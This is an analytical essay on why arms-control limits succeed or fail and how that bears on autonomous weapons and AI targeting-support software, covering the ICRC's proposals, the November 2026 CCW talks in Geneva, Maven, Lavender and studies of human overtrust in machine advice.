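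The rules on submarines failed mainly because crews couldn't follow them safely. Maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to get the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for the merchant crew. In 1914, German submarines mostly obeyed at first. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and later to ram submarines that surfaced.

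In February 1915 Germany declared a zone around Britain in which it would sink ships without warning. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. After American protests Germany restricted its attacks for a time, then abandoned the limits in January 1917. In 1930 and 1936 states reaffirmed the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning. At the start of the Second World War, Germany ordered its submarines to obey the rule but relaxed the order within weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

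A rule that a drone must wait for an operator's approval could have the same weakness. If the enemy jams the radio link, a drone under this rule can't attack, and its owner may lose it without hitting a target.

### Whether a limit needs verification

Coe and Vaynman make monitoring the central problem of arms control, while neither Crootof nor Watts lists it as a factor. Scharre and Lamberth fall between these positions, arguing that states need some way of seeing whether others comply, but not necessarily a formal system. The bans on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on gas had no inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had none either, but the ships it limited were hard to build in secret.

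The treaties limited different things, which explains much of this disagreement. The 1899 and 1925 treaties banned using a weapon, and soldiers can tell when they have been gassed. The chemical and nuclear weapons treaties that have inspectors cover things a state can make in secret. The biological weapons treaty also banned work that can be done in secret, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. So verification matters most when other states would not otherwise notice a violation.

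Many limits on AI would fall into that group even if they covered only use. Crootof generally expects a clear ban to expose violators, but not a ban on autonomous weapons, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a person or the weapon chose the target. An article in Communications of the ACM also argues that autonomous weapons differ in kind from those states have banned without inspections.

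### Bans that rest on stigma

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions seem to be exceptions, because they prohibit possession and rely on little inspection. A 1980 agreement allowed armies to lay mines near towns if they marked the minefields or put them close to a military target. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. Six campaigning organisations began an international effort in 1992 to stigmatise the weapon itself. 122 states signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997.

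By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. A similar treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed in 2008, and as of 2022 none of its members had used them. Each treaty's members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, which gives them a focal point as simple as "no gas". Both treaties make exceptions in how they define the weapon. The first allows anti-vehicle mines, and Australia made sure the second would allow an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank munitions.

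The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Crootof doubts that anyone can call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out.

In 2014 Finland and Ukraine suggested that they might leave the landmine treaty. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the border. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave, citing the threat from Russia. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Ukraine, which could not complete a withdrawal while at war, announced in July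 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty.

These states feared Russia, which had never joined the treaty and was laying mines in Ukraine. Better inspections would not have kept them in, because the treaty had never bound the neighbour they were arming against. They had accepted the ban when mines seemed to have little use, and left when that changed. Stigma still had some effect. The five states left openly, with the required six months' notice, and Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

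### Rivals with opposed aims

Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that limits between rivals who want different things will fail however they are designed. Trachtenberg writes that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while Russia and China are building up their forces to change it and so have no reason to accept limits that would stop them. The United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France but doesn't need one.

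This is the deadlock described in the last section. Trachtenberg's main historical example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. American officials expected limits on missile defences to give the Soviet Union less reason to build offensive missiles. Instead, the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American missiles came after the treaty.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that arms control is mostly something adversaries do. The two sides don't need to trust each other or share a worldview, as long as both see a benefit in avoiding a particular cost or risk. The Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and SALT II by developing a new missile. Neither violation ended the treaty it breached, and the superpowers signed the INF Treaty in 1987, two years before resolving the violations.

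The INF Treaty is weaker evidence than it looks, since Egel and Vaynman themselves note that Soviet leaders had become less worried about secrecy by then. Restraint in using gas during the Second World War is a stronger reply to Trachtenberg, because Britain and Germany kept to a mutual limit while trying to destroy each other's governments. But neither was relying on gas to win. Opposed aims probably do most to prevent limits on the weapons that a state's plans depend on, and Trachtenberg is writing about such weapons, above all China's and Russia's growing nuclear forces.

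New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. It allowed one extension, which the two countries used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. But the treaty had stayed in force for fifteen years, even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so hostility alone doesn't explain when it ended.

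### Who gives up more

Two states may both want a limit and be able to verify it, but disagree about its terms. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, treats this disagreement as a separate barrier. Both governments benefit from avoiding an arms race, but each also wants the best deal it can get, and if one seems eager to negotiate, the other may demand more. For example, a Russian official who wants nuclear talks may face colleagues who would rather withhold them as leverage over Ukraine. Weisiger adds that governments feared the consequences of failure enough to make concessions after the Cuban missile crisis, but don't today.

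The problem is worse when one side is ahead, because the same rule then burdens one side more than the other. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Britain, which had one of the two largest surface fleets, proposed banning submarines. France and others refused, saying that the fault lay in how navies used them. Delegates at the 1899 Hague conference had seen the submarine as a weapon for countries that could not afford a large fleet, so a ban on every navy's submarines would have favoured Britain.

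The same conference agreed on unequal limits for large warships. For every 5 tons allowed to Britain and to the United States, Japan could have 3, and France and Italy 1.75 each. This roughly preserved the existing balance and spared all five an expensive arms race. But Japan resented its share, and in the mid-1930s it left the talks on renewal and let the limits lapse after 14 years.

Egel and Vaynman suggest that states trade limits on different weapons instead of insisting on equal numbers of the same one. The United States, for instance, might have to negotiate over its missile defences to get what it wants from Russia. With AI, one state might accept limits on its targeting software if its rival accepted limits on its larger drone fleet.

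The terms of such a trade would be hard to set. The naval powers could bargain in tons, but states have no agreed unit for the quality of software, and a state would be reluctant to reveal how good its own is. If both knew who was ahead, the leader would want to freeze the existing balance and the other would want to catch up first. A complete ban would remove the need to compare their software, but the leader would have to give up more.

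## Weapons that select and attack targets on their own

A complete ban on autonomous weapons would cover both a warship's last defence against missiles and a drone that hunts soldiers. Navies depend on their missile defences and would refuse to switch them off, while drones that hunt soldiers have fewer supporters. The three tests therefore give different results for different autonomous weapons, and states might limit some of these weapons even if they could never agree to limit them all.

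In a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes what these weapons have in common. After a person activates the weapon, it attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a stored "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. A weapon can fit this description without AI, as a landmine does, with a weight on its pressure plate as the target profile.

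### How each kind attacks, and where a person last decides

A warship's radar tracks approaching objects, and a computer works out their speed and course. If the crew has switched the close-range gun to automatic, it fires at anything whose speed and course resemble a missile's. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, too little time for a sailor to study a screen, decide and aim. The crew may have switched on the automatic mode hours earlier, and nobody has to approve each shot, although an operator usually watches and can stop the gun. Similar systems protect bases and tanks. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most of today's autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time.

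The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by watching video from its camera, finds a truck and marks it on the screen. The software stores what the truck looks like. In the last few hundred metres, the drone drops behind a hill or flies into jamming and the pilot loses the video, but the software keeps steering towards the truck. The pilot made the last decision a few seconds before the explosion. If a person has already chosen the target, the ICRC does not count "locking on" to it as autonomous attack. The Pentagon's directive would also class such a drone as semi-autonomous.

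Whether the drone stays in that category depends on what its software does when it loses sight of the truck. Suppose the truck drives under some trees and two trucks come out. If the software breaks off the attack, the pilot's choice still stands. If it attacks whichever truck looks more like the stored picture, the software has made part of the choice. If the radio link fails before the pilot has marked anything and the drone keeps looking for trucks, it no longer belongs in that category.

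A loitering weapon circles over an area until something fits its target profile. Israel's Harpy, an older example, listens for radar signals and dives on the transmitter. A commander chooses the area, the type of target and the length of the flight, and after launch nobody has to make any further decision. But the situation on the ground may change during the flight. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops and then returns. The bus is a lawful target only while the army is using it, whereas a warship or a military radar is one all day. The commander therefore has to judge before launch whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, and this gets harder as the area and the flight time grow.

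Autonomous weapons aimed at people attack whatever matches a profile of a human being. The simplest is the anti-personnel mine, and a newer one might be a drone that attacks anything with the shape and warmth of a body. The last human decision comes when someone lays the mine or launches the drone. The law forbids attacking a soldier who is surrendering or lying wounded, but that soldier is about as warm as one who is fighting. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. It also warns that police forces might use these weapons, and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them.

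### What an outsider can see

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with drones launched from trucks. It said it had used 117 drones, and that some had lost their signal and finished the mission with the help of AI along a planned route. Satellite pictures soon showed burnt-out bombers. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at around 20. People could argue about that number because they had pictures of the wreckage, but no picture could show which drones had lost contact with their pilots. Outsiders know about the software only because Ukraine chose to talk about it, which a state that had promised to keep a person in charge of every strike would not have done.

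The damage from a strike looks the same whether or not a person approved it. Clues such as reaction time and wreckage can help show whether someone did, but a careful violator can fake them. Sealed records of each authorisation could also help, though no state yet keeps such records for outsiders to check.

How much this matters depends on what the limit covers. If it exempts guns fixed to ships and bases, outsiders need only see what a gun is mounted on, not whether it is set to automatic. Engineers could also tell that some loitering weapons attack without human approval by examining a captured one. If a weapon flies for hours beyond the range of its ground station and has no satellite link or camera, no one can be approving its attacks.

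The hardest distinction to enforce is between a drone that finishes an attack on a truck its pilot marked ten seconds earlier and a drone that finds the truck itself, because the pilot's mark is the only difference.

A ban on weapons that target people would run into the same problem, because a dead soldier's injuries don't show whether a pilot was watching. In this case, though, investigators could also place a captured drone in front of a heated dummy, without marking it as a target, and see whether the drone tried to attack. If it did, that would be evidence about every drone running the same software. The owner could reply that the enemy had tampered with the drone or that only this one was faulty, so investigators would need to test several.

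### What jamming and speed reward

A piloted drone needs one radio link for commands and another for video, and a jammer can drown out either. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, Royal United Services Institute, 2025) found that between 60 and 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, CSIS, 2025) says that software that guides the drone by itself could raise the success rate from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. That would reduce the average number of drones needed for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two.

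These figures explain why both armies want the software, but the estimates are rough. Watling and Reynolds's failure rate implies that 20 to 40 percent of piloted drones succeeded, double Bondar's rate for drones without the software. Depending on which figures are right, the software could improve a drone's chance of success by less than twofold or by as much as eightfold.

The improvement also comes mainly from finishing an attack on a target that a person has chosen, so it is little evidence of what an army would gain by letting drones choose targets too. A state could keep most of the benefit under a rule that required a pilot to mark each target, so it would be less tempted to break that rule than a rule against all autonomy in flight. But it could also abandon the limit faster, because a drone that can recognise and follow a marked truck already has nearly everything it needs to search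 for one.

Companies' announcements are poor evidence of what happens at the front. In July 2025 Auterion, a maker of drone software, said that it would deliver 33,000 AI guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract, and that the kits let drones follow moving targets despite jamming. A planned delivery and a product description don't show how many kits soldiers used, how often the software took over, or how often it hit the right target. The 33,000 kits are also few compared with the more than a million drones that, according to Kallenborn, each side has built and fielded.

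Reports disagree about what to call the weapons now in use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote in 2026 that autonomous drones had already killed soldiers in Ukraine. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, also says that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons there. Le Poidevin's Reuters story, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026), instead refers to "semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. These sources may be describing some of the same drones, because one observer may call a drone autonomous if it steers itself for the last 300 metres, while another looks at whether a person or software picked the target. None of the three gives a count of attacks in which software picked the target. It is reasonable to conclude that drones that lock on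 to a target are in use and that some deaths have involved more autonomy than that, but nobody outside the Ukrainian and Russian armies can say how many.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Russian units, and then Ukrainian ones, began to fly drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, so jammers can't block them. It also adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees, and every drone still needs a pilot. But where the cable works, an army loses less by keeping a person in charge than one would expect from the jamming figures.

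Speed matters most in defence against missiles. A ten-second delay seldom makes a difference when the target is a parked truck or a trench. Speed may matter more widely as drones increasingly fight other drones, because an interceptor that waits for a pilot's decision could miss its target. A limit could allow for this without much difficulty, since a rule against autonomous attacks on people would still let states use autonomous weapons against missiles and uncrewed aircraft.

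Autonomous weapons aimed at people are harder to limit than humanitarian arguments sometimes suggest. Roman Kostenko, a senior Ukrainian legislator, told the *New York Times* in March 2025 that drones were causing about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. Infantry are therefore among the main targets of drones, the weapon that armies most want to automate. An army short of pilots would benefit from drones that could find soldiers without human help, and would benefit more if the enemy could jam or cut every control link.

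### "No people" and "human control"

Most governments in the UN talks say that people must keep control over the use of force. The ICRC reads existing law as requiring control over a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", though not necessarily direct control over the weapon at every stage. Under this reading, a commander who sends a radar-hunting weapon over open sea for twenty minutes may well be in control of it, but one who sends the same weapon over a city for six hours may not be.

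A rule requiring commanders to stay in control suits lawyers because it adapts to the situation, and diplomats because governments that disagree about particular weapons can all accept it. The same flexibility makes it a poor focal point, because two states could look at the same flight over a city and disagree in good faith about whether the commander was in control. Each would suspect the other of choosing the convenient answer.

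The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* instead recommends that states adopt two prohibitions and strictly regulate all other autonomous weapons. States would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and they would ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. They would limit the other weapons by type of target and by the duration, area and scale of the operation, and would use them only where there are no civilians and a person can intervene. The table compares how the two approaches would probably treat particular weapons.

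| Weapon | "Human control" rule | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles | Allowed if the crew can stop it | Allowed |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a marked target | Allowed | Not covered, because a person chose the target |
| Weapon that searches for tanks or radars | Depends on area, time and what the commander can foresee | Allowed within set limits |
| Weapon that searches for buses or vans | Depends on the same things | Prohibited, because these are not military by nature |
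| Weapon that searches for people | Disputed | Prohibited |
| Swarm whose members adapt to one another | Disputed | Probably prohibited as unpredictable |

The prohibition on targeting people is the closest to being as simple as "no gas", because it doesn't depend on how long the weapon flies or how carefully the commander planned. The ICRC's proposed wording would cover any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. Governments already know how to apply that phrase, because the landmine treaty uses it to define an anti-personnel mine.

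The prohibition would also restrict armies less than it first appears to. A pilot could still mark an enemy soldier and let the software finish the attack, because the ICRC's definition doesn't cover locking on. The prohibition would cover only attacks in which no person had chosen the victim. Some cases would still be awkward. Russian troops have attacked on motorcycles, for example, and a weapon with a target profile for motorcycles would in practice be targeting the riders. The separate restriction to objects that are military by nature would exclude motorcycles, since most are civilian.

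The ban on unpredictable weapons is much less clear, because its scope depends on the word "sufficiently". The ICRC argues that a weapon which keeps learning after activation would probably be indiscriminate, and so would some swarms, because a commander could predict their behaviour only as a set of probabilities. But artillery officers also work with probabilities. A program that correctly identifies tanks 99 times out of 100 may be predictable enough to use, even if no engineer can explain any single answer. To apply the ban, states would have to agree on how to test a weapon, in what weather and terrain to test it, and what error rate to accept. They have no such standard, and each would have to test its own weapons in secret.

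The draft text that governments have been discussing omits the clearest limits. In August 2026 the ICRC complained that the draft did not prohibit targeting people, and that negotiators had removed a provision in earlier versions restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. Negotiators had kept a detailed requirement for human judgement and control, which is the easiest language to agree on but the hardest to use as a clear limit.

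### The arguments for and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty start from the laws of war, which require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions. The ICRC argues that these duties assume that a person is judging a particular situation, while the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know which target will set it off. New rules would define the limits for engineers and officers. The ICRC also wants states to act early, because weapons become harder to restrict once armies have organised themselves around them. It cites the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the ban on blinding lasers.

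The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for binding rules "before it is too late" (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that without decisive action civilians would be "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving military technology.

The United States replies that international humanitarian law already provides a framework for the conduct of war. Le Poidevin reports that the United States therefore wants something closer to guidelines than a treaty, that its position hardened during 2026, and that Russia, India and Turkey support it. In a 2018 paper for the UN experts, the United States argued that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians by making weapons more accurate. Russia agrees that existing law covers these weapons. According to Jurist, Russia has also argued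 that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The two sides agree on more than their speeches suggest. Both accept that existing law applies, and this law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a military target. If the treaty only restated that law, the United States would give up little by joining. The dispute must therefore be mainly about the treaty's new parts, such as the ban on targeting people, or about being bound at all.

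The American argument also fails to show that existing law can serve as a mutual limit. Existing law may be enough to judge whether a particular attack was a crime, but it doesn't give two rivals a limit that each can expect the other to keep, because each applies the law to its own weapons in private. A treaty would help only if it set such a limit, and the current drafts mostly don't.

In the accounts of the November talks, neither the United States nor Russia based its objection on the difficulty of catching cheaters. Oye's advice is to suspect deadlock in such a case. A government that wanted the limit but feared that others would break it would ask for inspections or complain that they were impossible. These two governments seem to prefer having no binding rule even if others would obey one. They may have reasons they don't state in public, and refusing to negotiate a broad treaty doesn't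 prove that they would refuse a narrow one. But better verification would probably not have changed the outcome in Geneva.

### Geneva, November 2026

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026 by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. The resolution called on the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". It did not say that the instrument had to be binding, so the vote does not show how many states want a treaty.

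Other counts are lower because they measure support for more specific and demanding commitments. Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that 130 countries support a binding instrument and only about a dozen oppose one. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted the states that accepted the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations. About a dozen supported the most ambitious timetable. The states that accepted the draft still far outnumber the open opponents of a treaty.

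Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention, before the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

China's position lies between the camps. It was not among the five countries that voted against the October resolution. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and that the CCW is the right place to do it. This commits China to a treaty in principle, but not to a date. China also wants a narrow ban. A working paper it submitted in 2022 listed several features of an unacceptable weapon, one of which is that nobody can stop it once it has started. A drone with a working off switch would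 lack that feature, so China could presumably keep it.

The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Løvold's later report, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the conference of 16 to 21 November. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets to mark them as disputed. On Friday afternoon, a new draft used the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, treaty supporters retreated from a protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

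Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the draft. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. According to delegates, the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had preferred voluntary norms throughout, and in November 2026 the news site The Science Diplomat reported that the US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

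The final decision gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or something weaker. Jurist quotes the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, calling this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Thöni has a point, since the experts now have to write an instrument rather than discuss what one might contain. But any member can block the result in 2028 as easily as in 2026, and the decision no longer mentions prohibitions.

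The majority could write a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Løvold expects states that are serious about limits to do so. They could adopt the ban on targeting people without the agreement of Russia or the United States. Such a treaty might build a stigma against these weapons over time, but it would not bind the armies with the most experience of them. Its members near Russia would also have the same reason to leave it that they had for leaving the landmine treaty.

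The Pentagon plans to bring its drone programmes together under a new command, DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo is dated 30 November, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, and the command is due to start work by 1 October 2027. Much of what it runs may still have human pilots, and American rules on senior review will still apply. But the command will have a budget, a staff and officers whose careers depend on its weapons. If it starts on schedule, it will have been operating for months when the experts in Geneva finish their draft, and the United States will be deciding whether to limit weapons that one of its own commands was created to use.

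## Software that recommends targets to people

An army can require a person to approve every strike and still let software propose most of the targets. The person then reviews the software's list, often with little time for each target. Israel and the United States have used such decision-support systems in large air campaigns, and journalists have learned a good deal about how the approval works in practice.

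### From sensor data to a strike

The American Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the steps, partly from documents of the main contractor, Palantir:

1. The system collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources.
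2. Image-recognition models find possible targets in live video and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen.
3. An analyst checks the label and selects the target.
4. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can now ask for lists of targets, such as radar stations or senior officers, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system reviews the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

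The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have two well-known tools, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other objects as targets, and Lavender, which recommends people. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, describes the older procedure. An analyst confirmed each finding with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer validated the target before it entered the "target bank". The Gospel shortens the analyst's part by searching intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military targets, and giving their coordinates.

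+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which revealed the second tool, reports that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. According to the Post's sources, sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers or addresses could raise the score. The army chose the score above which a person became a potential target.

The IDF (2024) rejects this description. In an account last updated in October 2026, it calls Lavender a general-purpose database for cross-referencing existing intelligence. It says an analyst must independently examine every suggestion, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike. But Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

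### More targets, and less time for each

The table gives the main figures for how much the software speeds up the work. The Post reported the first, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) the second, and CSIS the other two.

| System | Without the software | With it | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | 50 new targets a year | 100 a day | Aviv Kohavi, former Israeli chief of staff |
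| Gospel and related tools | 50–100 in 300 days, from 20 officers | About 200 in 10–12 days | Tal Mimran, former IDF legal adviser |
| Maven, in exercises | More than 2,000 staff | About 20 staff for similar performance | Assessment of a US Army corps |
| Maven, first day of the 2026 Iran war | About a tenth as many targets | More than 1,000 targets | CSIS |

These figures measure different things. Kohavi's numbers imply a speed-up of about 700 times, while Mimran estimated at least 50. Both count targets the software suggested, and officers may have approved fewer. Armies also prepare many targets before a war, so the first day in Iran is better evidence of how fast Maven helped staff plan strikes than of how fast it found new targets.

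Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that American forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, an article about Israel's systems, reports more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, but CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* attributes a nearly identical figure to Israel and the United States together, with Israel probably responsible for more than half. The pace later fell because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest, limits that software can't remove.

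How long people spend on each target is more disputed. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand, found about 90 percent correct, and then let officers adopt the rest without looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, only to check that the target was a man. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those listed were not militants. The error rate was probably higher on days when the army ran short of targets and lowered the threshold, because Lavender then began to mark police and civil defence workers.

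Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the early reports of seconds-long checks were likely incorrect, and cite the Post's investigation. The Post reported that checks took from three minutes to five hours. But it also reported that the army cut the number of human sources required for a Lavender prediction from two to one when the war began, that some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any corroboration, and that at times soldiers only had to confirm that the target was male. The 20-second figure is therefore believable for the worst reviews, though it is a poor estimate of the usual one. The IDF's denial mostly describes what its rules require, and officers may have ignored those rules.

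Reviews get shorter because long ones require many more analysts. If the software suggests 100 targets a day and each review takes five hours, the army needs more than 60 analysts working eight-hour shifts. At three minutes per review, one analyst can check all 100 in five hours.

### How readily people follow the machine

A person's approval is a safeguard only if that person would reject a bad recommendation. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this on 135 people in a simulated drone mission. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, though participants did not know this. They could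 then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

Participants' first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, little better than chance.

Kahn and colleagues found much less deference among future army officers. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then received advice from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst. The comparison group was 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Across all the trials analysed, including many in which the advice was right, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. When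 the advice was wrong, the chance of following it, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This mistake can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

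The difference between the experiments is probably largely due to whether people could check the advice. In the trials analysed, the aircraft pictures showed enough for people to work out the answer, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a brief memory to rely on. An officer who hears a man's voice on an intercepted call is more like Holbrook's participants, because the voice doesn't show whether the man is a militant.

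Participants in both studies also gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. An officer reviewing a computer-generated list sees the machine's answer first and has no earlier judgement to defend, so real reviewers may defer more than the cadets did. Time pressure could increase that deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a medical experiment, pathologists relied more on AI advice when they had to hurry, though they were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment. Training may help with this bias, but it can't help much if commanders order their staff to accept the list, as +972 Magazine's sources say happened with Lavender.

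### Whether the software spares civilians

The strongest argument for these systems is that people make terrible mistakes without them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Software could reverse that and leave more time for checking. It can also use drone footage and phone signals to estimate how many civilians are in an area, as Israel's does. One officer who had used Lavender had more trust in a statistical system than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The IDF says that its tools have reduced harm to civilians, and Stanley argues that people and machines can catch each other's errors.

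This argument is about mistakes per target, but the number of targets matters too. Suppose an army strikes 10 targets a day and gets one in ten wrong. If software halves the error rate but lets the army strike 100 targets a day, mistaken strikes rise from one a day to five. Defenders of the software can argue that faster strikes save lives overall by shortening a war, which may be true in some wars, but the war in Gaza had lasted 14 months when the Post published its investigation.

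The software also makes some policies practical that were not before. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that early in the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, after previously allowing none for low-ranking targets. The IDF says it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually. If the sources are right, commanders, not Lavender, chose those numbers, but they could not have applied them on such a scale without a quick way to name tens of thousands of junior militants. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used the tools more for speed than accuracy, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

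The American evidence is thinner. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) uses records from the monitoring group Airwars to compare Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. From the two years before to the two years after, alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, so deaths per strike rose by about a third.

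This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. According to Lawfare, American operators in Somalia also found the early software useless and disconnected it, so it may have played no part in many of the strikes. The figures are still evidence against any claim that Maven made that campaign safer for civilians.

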